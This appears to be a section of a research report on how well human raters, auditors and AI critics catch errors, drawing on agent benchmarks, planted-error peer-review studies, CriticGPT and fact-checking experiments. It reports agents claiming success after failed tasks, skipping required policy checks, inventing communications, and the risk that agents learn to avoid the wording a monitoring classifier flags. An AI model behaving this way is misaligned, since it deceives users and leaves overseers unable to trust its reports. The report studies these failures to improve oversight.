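The main data are 9,876 published runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An agent talks to a simulated customer and can change the company's records. A program then checks whether the final records are correct, so an agent that confirms a refund without issuing it fails, however convincing its message. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message and left the unclear ones in a separate group. A manual check of 200 runs matched this sorting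 91.5% of the time.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| Failures reported as success | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Failures the agent admitted | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Wrong share of reported successes | 11% | 12% | 0.4% |

The last row is calculated from Advani's figures, assuming that agents reported all their real successes as successes. A customer who believed every report of success would have a false-approval rate of 45% with the airline, and about one in nine of the reports they accepted would be false.

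The share of failures reported as success ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. If a developer trained an agent on the approval of people who believed its reports, they would approve real successes more often than failures by about 87 percentage points for GPT-5.2, but only 21 for the Qwen model. Training would still favour real success, though much more weakly, and would not discourage the agent from claiming success after a failure.

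The rate may be low in the telecoms tasks because the simulated customer can check independently whether the problem is fixed, whereas the airline and retail customers have only the agent's word. A customer who can see that a phone still has no signal will not accept that the problem is solved. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecoms is the only domain of this kind, it has just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other ways too. Giving the simulated airline customers access to their own bookings, with everything else unchanged, would test it.

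Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Agents there record success or failure in a database, so the labels don't depend on anyone's reading of a message. Among 1,879 failed runs with a record, agents had recorded success in 75.8%. The figure doesn't apply to agents in general, because the models were older and Advani excluded runs with no record and agent designs that always record success. False success was more common on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%), so a person who checks only the difficult jobs may miss many of these failures.

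Where a program can check the records directly, that is the best remedy. Where it can't, software can choose which runs a person should read. Advani trained a simple classifier, which looks for telltale wording, to flag the 10% of tau2-bench runs most likely to be false successes. It caught 72% of them, and about half of its flags were false alarms. In 1,000 runs that either succeeded or falsely reported success, a person who read the 100 flagged runs would find about 50 of the roughly 70 false successes, compared with about seven in 100 runs picked at random. An agent could learn to avoid the telltale wording if developers trained it against the classifier. When Advani rewrote honest reports of failure in a confident style, the classifier's verdict changed in 20–25% of cases.

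### Finding the step where a run went wrong

To find out why an agent failed, or whether it behaved properly when it succeeded, someone has to read its trajectory, the full record of its messages and actions. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, reports that failed runs averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. At 250 words a minute, reading one would take more than three hours, about 13 times as long as a passage from the reading test that Wen and colleagues used. The *SearchAuditor* researchers considered it too slow for annotators to read every run in full without guidance, so they first had a language model mark the places where errors seemed likely.

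Coding runs present the same difficulty. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps in total. A model drafted labels for each run, then two people read the whole run and corrected the labels.

Studies of such labels usually report how well people agree with each other, using a statistic called kappa. If p is the share of cases in which two people agree, and q is the share expected if each gave their usual mix of answers at random, then

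κ = (p − q) / (1 − q).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It matters here because two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads carefully.

| Source | What people had to decide | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) | Whether a run on a computer completed its task | 0.77–0.88 |
| *CodeTracer* (2026) | Which step was critical to the failure of a coding run | 0.73 |
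| *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) | Which step was critical to the failure of a long coding run | 0.67 |

People agree more about whether a run succeeded than about where it went wrong, and the difference is larger than the table suggests. In *TRAJDEBUG*, three people each labelled 110 runs, and in 24 of them no two people chose the same step. The 0.67 excludes those 24 runs.

The percentages behind the highest figures also slightly overstate the annotators' reliability, because some agreement happens by chance. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, two people agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 90%, so nearly all of the runs must have received the same verdict. For another agent, the two people agreed on 89.2% of runs and kappa was 0.77, which implies chance agreement of only about 53%.

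In *CodeTracer*, annotators began with the output of the failed test and traced the failure back step by step to the original mistake. They also had the correct solution and could run the code. Working backward saves a lot of searching, but only when the reader already knows that the run failed, and someone who receives a confident report of success has no failed test to start from.

Help from a model may also make people agree for the wrong reason. Both annotators in *Failure as a Process* began from the same AI draft, and their agreement was high, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), people looked for false statements in the runs of industrial agents without seeing an AI judge's verdict. One group agreed with the judge 65% of the time, and another 60%. The two papers used different measures and tasks, so the gap does not prove that the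 drafts influenced people. Giving the draft to a random half of the annotators would show how much it influenced them. High agreement also would not establish that the step they chose was the real cause of the failure.

Some people who work with agents every day have stopped reading much of what the agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher wrote, under the pseudonym roon, that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. These remarks show that this happens at a leading laboratory, but not how often people approve an agent's actions without reading them.

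### Judging the result and judging the path

Checking an agent's result takes less work than reading its run, and people agree more often about the result. But an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Advani cites a study of an earlier version of tau2-bench in which Cao, Driouich and Thomas found that 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes had broken the rules, for example by skipping required policy checks or inventing communications.

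| What the rater checks | What the check can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | Failures that the agent admits | False success |
| The final state of the records | False success | Broken rules on the way to a correct result |
| The whole run | Both, if the rater reads carefully | Errors that the rater overlooks or that the record leaves out |

The choice also affects training. Rewarding only the final state would favour an agent that skips a slow identity check, as long as the booking ends up right. Rewarding how the run looks to a rater could favour an agent that produces a tidy record by hiding errors, as in Lang and colleagues' installation example. Rewarding both gives the agent less to gain from skipping checks or hiding errors, but someone has to read some of the runs.

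As with comprehension audits, a small sample is enough to discover a common problem. If 27% of successful runs break a rule, a rater who always recognises a violation has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 15 randomly chosen runs. Reading them would take about 50 hours if each were as long as the runs in *SearchAuditor*. If only one run in a thousand contained a violation, the rater would need to read about 4,600 runs, which would take about 15,000 hours, to have the same chance of finding one. Nobody is likely to read that much, so people who check for rare violations rely on software to choose what they read, and they miss whatever it does not flag.

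## Planted-error studies of peer review and auditing

Code review records show what reviewers wrote, but not what they missed. In the 1990s, medical journal editors began to measure what peer reviewers missed. They inserted errors into research papers, sent the papers out for review, and counted how many of the errors the reviewers reported. These reviewers were experts and had far more time than most people who rate AI answers.

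### Errors inserted into medical papers

Godlee et al. (1998) ran one such experiment at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. *Peer review*, an editorial in the same journal (Smith, 1997), reported that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

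Godlee et al. hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither step changed how many weaknesses they found. One group did not know it was in a study and did no worse than the others, so knowing about the study doesn't seem to have made reviewers much more careful, although with about 44 reviewers per group, the study could have missed a small effect. Reviewers who did not know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, so their verdicts depended on more than the number of weaknesses they found.

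In the same year, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (*Who reviews the reviewers?*) sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a made-up trial of a migraine treatment with 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of the 199 reviewers who gave a recommendation, 117 recommended rejection, 67 revision and 15 acceptance. About two-thirds did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The largest experiment was also at the *BMJ*. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of clinical trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and they knew that the papers were part of a study. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported which errors they found.

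| Experiment | Errors counted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee et al. | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | 3.4 | 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

A lack of time does not seem to explain these results. Reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' trial spent an average of nearly two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a pooled analysis of several trials.

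The reviewers often recommended rejection anyway, which Schroter and colleagues considered the most appropriate verdict for all three papers. On the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. But a paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to notice that something is wrong. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error, the chance of missing all nine is only about 5%, compared with 71% for a paper with a single error. An AI answer with one small flaw, like the later solutions from Kirchner and colleagues' deceptive prover, is closer to the single-error case.

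Reviewers also differed by more than chance would explain. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors caught per reviewer for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of noticing each error, it would be about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently more able or thorough than others, and a developer could use planted errors to identify the better raters.

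### Reviewers who stop after three fatal flaws

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, was one of the reviewers in a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors. She later explained in a letter that she had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to review it more closely if they wanted, but they never asked. She suspected that many other reviewers had done the same. If so, a low count of reported errors would show only that reviewers had stopped once they found enough to recommend rejection.

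Schroter and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their trial, but it does not explain the 16% of reviewers who found nothing or those who thought the paper worth publishing. In Baxt and colleagues' study, reviewers who rejected the paper found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who would have accepted it found 17%. Reviewers who ask for revisions have every reason to list the faults that need fixing, so 30% is probably close to what they noticed.

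Schroter and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that participants were not assigned to treatments fairly by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject one. Reviewers who did not reject the papers mostly seem to have missed the errors, although some may have seen one and thought the authors could fix it.

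The appeal of a paper's findings also affects how closely reviewers check it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues, who gave 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers of the positive version found fewer errors, rated its methods higher and were more likely to recommend publishing it. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were similarly lenient towards confident answers, so expertise does not seem to remove this leniency.

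### Whether training helps reviewers

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues trained one group in person for a day, sent another a package to study at home and gave a control group no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the in-person group found 2.96 major errors, the home-study group 3.14 and the control group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the figures were 3.18, 3.37 and 2.71, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

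The difference shrank because the control group improved, not because the trained groups got worse. The third paper may have been easier, and weaker reviewers may have dropped out by then. Reviewers who left before the second paper had found fewer errors in the first than those who stayed (2.11 compared with 2.67).

Training had a longer-lasting effect on the verdicts. On the third paper, 91% of the reviewers who had studied at home recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group, so training reduced false approvals from 26% to 9%. But all three papers were bad, so we can't tell from the trial how trained reviewers would have judged a good one. If training had only made them harsher, they would also have rejected more sound papers, and the approval gap between sound and bad papers might not have grown. The extra errors they found in the second paper suggest that at least part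 of the improvement was real.

Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors. Its pooled analysis of several trials found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though results varied widely between trials.

Reviewers did better on a narrower task with a checklist. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, researchers trained junior scientists to use an online tool for checking whether a trial report includes specific information. The trained reviewers spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. A checklist makes missing information easier to notice, but a report can include every item and still reach the wrong conclusion.

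### A fake paper sent to 304 journals

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested journals instead of individual reviewers. He wrote a paper about a cancer drug extracted from a lichen, attributed it to invented scientists and submitted versions of it to 304 open-access journals, which were free to read and charged authors a fee. In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in Science, he claimed that anyone with more than high-school chemistry who could read a basic graph should have spotted the paper's flaws.

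By the time his article appeared, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) reports that 29 of the others seemed to be abandoned and 20 were still considering it. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and 70% of those accepted it. That implies that about 56% of the journals with no visible review accepted it, so review by itself did not make acceptance less likely. Most reviews dealt with layout, formatting and language.

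Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on the paper's scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those despite the comments. According to Columbia Journalism Review, when a journal raised a serious problem, Bohannon sent back a "revised" version with more photographs of lichens, better formatting and more detail on the methods, but left every fatal flaw in place.

The test is weak evidence about careful journals. Bohannon found 121 of his targets only on a list of possibly predatory publishers, which collect fees without doing much checking. According to the BMJ (2013), the journals that rejected the paper included *PLoS One* and two from the large publisher Hindawi. The neuroscientist Björn Brembs objected that Bohannon had no control group because he had sent nothing to subscription journals. The journals also earned money by accepting papers, while a rater paid a fixed rate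 per verdict has no such incentive.

### How auditors check firms they know less well

Peer reviewers usually know about as much as the authors they judge. Financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are accurate, know much less about the company than its managers do, so in that respect they resemble raters judging a model that knows more than they do.

Auditors partly overcome this by choosing their own samples and checking them against records managers do not control. Suppose a company says customers owe it $10 million. The auditor picks 60 of those dollars at random and writes to the customers who supposedly owe them. If 5% of the total is fictitious, the auditor has about a 95% chance of picking at least one fictitious dollar, by the same arithmetic as for comprehension audits.

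The auditor does not need to understand the company's products or strategy to do this. But if managers can arrange convincing replies for four-fifths of the fictitious debts, the chance of exposing the fraud falls to about 45%. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, although its auditor had approved its accounts for years.

Auditors need expertise even when they can check outside records. In an experiment by Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), experienced auditors searched working papers for planted errors and found more of them when the client was in an industry they specialised in. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, reported that in around 40% or slightly more of the audits it inspected for 2022 to 2024, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The regulator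 deliberately inspects riskier audits, and accounts can be correct even when the auditors gathered too little evidence.

Fraud surveys measure detection more directly. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported that tips exposed 43% of the cases its members investigated, and outside audits only 3%. Outside auditors look for misstatements large enough to mislead investors, so they often miss smaller thefts. The survey omits frauds that nobody found, and nobody can count the frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred. Even so, companies would catch far fewer frauds if they relied on outside auditors alone.

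Much of this carries over to AI answers made up of many separate facts. A rater can pick citations at random and look them up without being an expert in the subject, as long as the model did not write the sources. Random checks work badly for a proof or a program, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole answer. Auditors can tolerate small errors in the accounts, but a rater who reads 60 random lines of a 1,000-line program has only a 6% chance of seeing its one faulty line.

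### AI as a peer reviewer

Researchers have recently compared AI reviewers with human ones, usually without planting errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with the official reviews of their original manuscripts. They gave the same manuscripts to three AI models, which could also read the supplementary files, run the code and search the web. Forty-five scientists, who had no list of the papers' true errors, spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms.

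The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

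The AI reviewers made more mistaken criticisms than the best human reviewer, but fewer trivial ones. The last column somewhat favors the AI reviewers, because Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the average human review contained almost nine. Across all the papers, the best human reviewers earned 544 ratings in that column and GPT-5.2 earned 259, so an author who wanted as many useful comments as possible would have done better with the best human reviewer.

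These percentages measure the quality of reviewers' criticisms, not the share of a paper's errors that a reviewer found. The overlap between reviewers gives a rough estimate of that share. If two reviewers search independently, the share of the first reviewer's criticisms that the second also makes is about the share of all the paper's problems that the second finds. In Kim and colleagues' data, a second human made 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI reviewer made 27.1%. Both figures fall within the 25% to 34% of errors that reviewers found in the planted-error experiments. The estimate is crude because editors may choose reviewers with different expertise, and many criticisms suggest improvements rather than identify errors.

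Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding independent ones would. Three reviewers who each independently raised 27% of a human's criticisms would together raise about 61%. The three AI models raised 46%, because they often made the same points. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched none of the human ones, and 82% of those were correct, so one AI reviewer still adds something to a human panel.

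The scientists' judgments are less reliable than their raw agreement suggests. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28, because they called most criticisms correct and would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided ratings and came to 0.82. The scientists were also judging AI writing, the task this report is about. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude higher marks for evidence than the best human, and without gold labels nobody can tell how much of that came from more convincing presentation.

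Papers with known errors give researchers an answer key for testing reviewers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among those 91, although some of the others may have been real. Newer models should do better, but on Kim and colleagues' benchmark, which applies their experts' criteria automatically, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored only between 41% and 51% on F1, which combines the share of a reviewer's points that are good with the share of the good points it finds.

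### Where the analogy with AI raters breaks down

The peer-review experiments show that experts with plenty of time can miss about two-thirds of the serious errors in work from their own field. Raters with less expertise and only three minutes are unlikely to do better on work of similar difficulty. The argument that raters will fall behind depends on the premise that some wrong answers pass human judgment, and these results support it.

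Planted-error studies do not support the claim that raters fall further behind as models improve, because authors and reviewers were peers in all these experiments and the researchers never varied the author's ability. Boudreau's (2026) review of randomised experiments divides the factors involved in peer review into the submission, the author, the reviewers and the system around them. Testing whether raters fall further behind would require holding the reviewers and the system constant while the author became more capable, and no single human author can become more capable on demand.

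Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. An author who miscalculates a dose will carry the wrong figure through the rest of the paper, whereas an editor who plants the error by changing the figure in one place may leave a contradiction that reveals it. Deliberately corrupted papers also contain unusually many errors, which keeps a suspicious reviewer alert. Some of Schroter and colleagues' reviewers discovered through literature searches that the papers came from published articles. Of these, some assumed that the work must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder.

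The detection rate in a planted-error study depends on which errors the researcher plants, and the researcher can choose ones that reviewers tend to miss. Schroter and colleagues concluded that reviewers were especially poor at noticing errors in the context of a study, so a researcher who planted only errors of that kind would report much lower detection than one who planted biased randomisation.

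Human authors also do not learn from reviewers the way a model learns from raters. A scientist may learn to please reviewers from a few dozen reviews over a career, but RLHF adjusts a model on tens of thousands of judgments. Bohannon's cosmetic revisions are the nearest equivalent. He responded to criticism by changing only what could be seen at a glance, and some journals accepted the result. But he did this deliberately, and only once per journal. Emerson and colleagues' experiment shows that an attractive feature can make reviewers less critical, but it does not show what happens when an author keeps producing more of whatever worked.

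### A planted-error test for AI raters

Researchers could strengthen the missing comparison of model generations by adding planted errors to the models' own. They would insert the same kinds of errors into some of each model's correct answers, one per answer, and leave other correct answers unchanged. Using single errors would avoid the problem Greenhalgh described, because a rater who stops at the first flaw would have found the only one. The unchanged answers would show whether raters were catching more errors or just rejecting more answers overall.

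The planted errors would then act as a fixed yardstick for the errors that change from one generation to the next.

| Planted errors found | Models' own errors found | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falling | The models' errors have become harder to spot |
| Falling | Falling | The answers around the errors have become harder to check, or raters have less time |
| Steady | Steady | Raters are keeping up |

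For example, if raters found 60% of the planted errors in answers from every model generation, but 45% of an older model's own errors and 30% of a newer model's, the widening gap between planted errors and the models' own errors would be real. Without the planted errors, the fall from 45% to 30% might only mean that the newer model wrote longer answers. Researchers would have to check that the planted errors fit equally well into each model's answers, since a crude insertion would stand out more in polished text.

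The same raters should also judge two versions of each model, one trained on raters' approval and one not. Medical editors cannot do this with human authors, but developers routinely keep copies of their models from different stages of training.

The gold labels would take the most work. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists spent about 4.3 hours on each set of reviews they assessed. At that rate, checking the roughly 385 wrong answers the comparison needs would take more than 1,600 hours per generation, and finding them among the correct ones would take even longer. Starting with programming and mathematics would take less work because tests and proofs can settle most of the labels, but the results might not apply to fields such as medicine, where experts often disagree about what counts as an error.

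## AI assistance for raters: critiques, evidence and verdicts

Experts with hours available missed most of the errors that journal editors planted, so more time and better qualifications will not fully restore raters' ability to catch mistakes. Developers can also give raters an AI helper that points out possible errors, collects evidence for the rater to weigh, or states whether the answer is right.

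Researchers judge AI assistance against different baselines, and the same result can look good against one and poor against another. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment on recognising fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%.

- The unaided rater scored 55%. The assisted people beat this baseline by 14 points, so the help improved their judgement.
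- The AI alone scored 73%. The assisted people fell 4 points short, so their involvement made the result worse than the AI's own verdicts.
- The better of the two was the AI in this case, but on another task it may be the person. A combination is more accurate than simply choosing one of them only if it beats this baseline.

A company that requires a person to approve every answer may care only about the unaided rater, while a developer choosing how to label training data should care about the better of the two.

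### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) ran an early test of whether a model can help people see flaws in a model's work. Raters read a paragraph that summarised one aspect of a longer text and listed as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. Some also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt with a click.

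The summaries came from the model, from a person trying to write a good one, and from the same person trying to hide a flaw. Unaided raters found the hidden flaws, which work like planted errors, 27% of the time, and raters with critiques found them 45% of the time. Raters found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries without critiques and in 78% with them. Raters took slightly longer with critiques, mainly because they wrote down more flaws.

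Assisted raters might have reported more flaws merely because they accepted whatever the model suggested, so the people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each reported flaw was real. They accepted 71% of the flaws reported by assisted raters and 73% of those reported by unaided raters. But because assisted raters reported more flaws, the number of false ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. On a sound summary, every reported flaw would be false, and the team did not measure how often critiques led raters to reject sound summaries.

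The experiment compared assisted raters only with unaided ones. Its raters also listed flaws, whereas raters in RLHF usually choose the better of two answers. Saunders and colleagues had first tried comparisons, treating the combined judgement of five unaided people as correct. Critiques written by people made single raters more accurate, but critiques written by models produced gains too small to distinguish from chance.

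The team also tested whether critiques keep up as models grow. Raters found flaws less often in larger models' summaries, but the larger models' critiques of their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. This supports the view that checking can keep pace with more capable models. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as addition and alphabetising words, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

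They also found that a model may detect flaws that it does not explain. They had the model write two summaries and kept the one that its flaw detector rated higher. They then repeated the selection using the model's written critiques, which a person rated for seriousness. The detector picked better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models. A rater who relies on critiques would not hear about some flaws the model can detect.

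### Critiques of computer code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques on programs that ChatGPT had written for users. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. OpenAI used the rankings to train a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF.

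For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed programs themselves. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular software libraries or the bugs were hard.

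The choice of bugs affects this comparison. Inserted bugs favour CriticGPT because it trained on similar ones, although the team asked contractors to prefer bugs that a critic sometimes missed. The team's other test used real ChatGPT errors that a rater had already caught, which favours people. On these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those by people working alone 60% of the time.

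| | Contractor alone | CriticGPT alone | Contractor with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of serious problems | Lowest | Higher | About the same as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |

Contractors working with the AI critic found more real problems than contractors working alone, but they also reported more that didn't exist. They found about as many real problems as the AI alone and invented fewer. Which approach is better depends on how much harm false alarms do. The contractors started with the critic's comments already filled in, and they often deleted some but less often added their own, so they mostly filtered the critic's output.

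The critic can also filter its own comments. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write 28 versions of each critique and chose the one with the highest

score = reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also invent more. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. At any level of coverage, a person working with the critic invented fewer problems than the critic alone.

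CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This difference doesn't show how much critiques improved raters' ability to find errors, because the critic also chose which answers they reviewed again. Without gold labels, it is also unclear how many of the lowered ratings were correct. Still, raters did not simply obey the critic, since they left the rating more or less unchanged in three-quarters of cases.

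Critiques made no significant difference on the hardest problems. Researchers paired correct and incorrect solutions to competitive programming problems, as judged by tests, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Contractors did worse as the problems got harder. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had only one attempt to find the fault. More computing power for the critic might have changed the result, but the team did not study that in depth. The result is worrying because the experiment resembles the situation critics are supposed to fix, in which people can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

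McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted ratings, because it would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but noted that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases, which adding more raters would not average out.

### What OpenAI reports using since

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in 2024, in *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, it said it was beginning to integrate similar models into its RLHF labelling. A later post on its alignment blog describes a code reviewer that it trained as part of its coding models. OpenAI says this reviewer automatically examines every internal pull request and has caught problems serious enough to block a launch. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw a short program on its own, the reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. OpenAI says both abilities help it catch more faults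 with fewer false alarms.

The company puts precision, the share of warnings that are correct, ahead of recall, the share of faults that the reviewer finds. An invented example shows why. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty, a cautious reviewer might flag five of the faulty changes and one sound one, while an eager reviewer flags eight faulty changes and 30 sound ones. If engineers tire of false alarms and ignore half of the eager reviewer's warnings, they will catch four faults, one fewer than with the cautious reviewer. But the cautious reviewer misses five faults among the 94 changes it doesn't flag, and an engineer who takes the lack of a warning as approval will release them.

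### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Google DeepMind tested a different arrangement, in which the AI gives most of the verdicts and people judge only the cases where it is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) used 1,918 factual sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Bard (now Gemini) gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters checked each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

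The AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict, which was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Members of the public recruited online, who could also search the web, judged 75.1% correctly. Combining several people's votes on each sentence raised their accuracy, but it stayed below the AI's, at 80.6% according to the paper's main text and 84.7% according to its appendix.

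The AI was right about only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while the raters' majority verdict was right about 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could see the AI's search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy | Sentences misjudged |
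|---|---|---|
| Single unaided rater | 75.1% | About 478 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | About 236 |
| AI, with unaided raters on doubtful sentences | 89.3% | About 205 |
| AI, with evidence-assisted raters on doubtful sentences | 91.3% | About 167 |

Both combinations beat the AI alone, which was the better of the two. But the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

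The method depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. About 125 of its 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about, which no rater saw. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least provide an estimate of how many errors they contain.

### Why evidence helped and verdicts did not

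Jain and colleagues then compared nine kinds of help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 raters. Some groups saw only search results or the selected evidence (quotations with links to their sources). Others also saw the AI's reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. Only evidence with search results significantly raised individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%.

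The other kinds of help look less useless when the sentences are divided by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

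The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. If q is the share of sentences on which the AI is right, then

rater's accuracy = q × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

With q at 60.5%, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 9 points on the sentences the AI judged correctly and lowered it by about 6.5 points on the others. The small net gain could easily be chance. The loss is over-reliance, since raters judged those sentences worse than they would have without help. Taking a majority vote on those sentences would lower accuracy further, as it did for the students who sorted blood cells. Five such raters, judging independently, would reach the right majority verdict only 41% of the time.

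Evidence probably avoids this because it leaves the rater to reach the conclusion. A quotation can be accurate and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A verdict gives the rater an answer to accept, and an explanation adds reasons to accept it. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the output might mislead them, but raters still relied on it too much.

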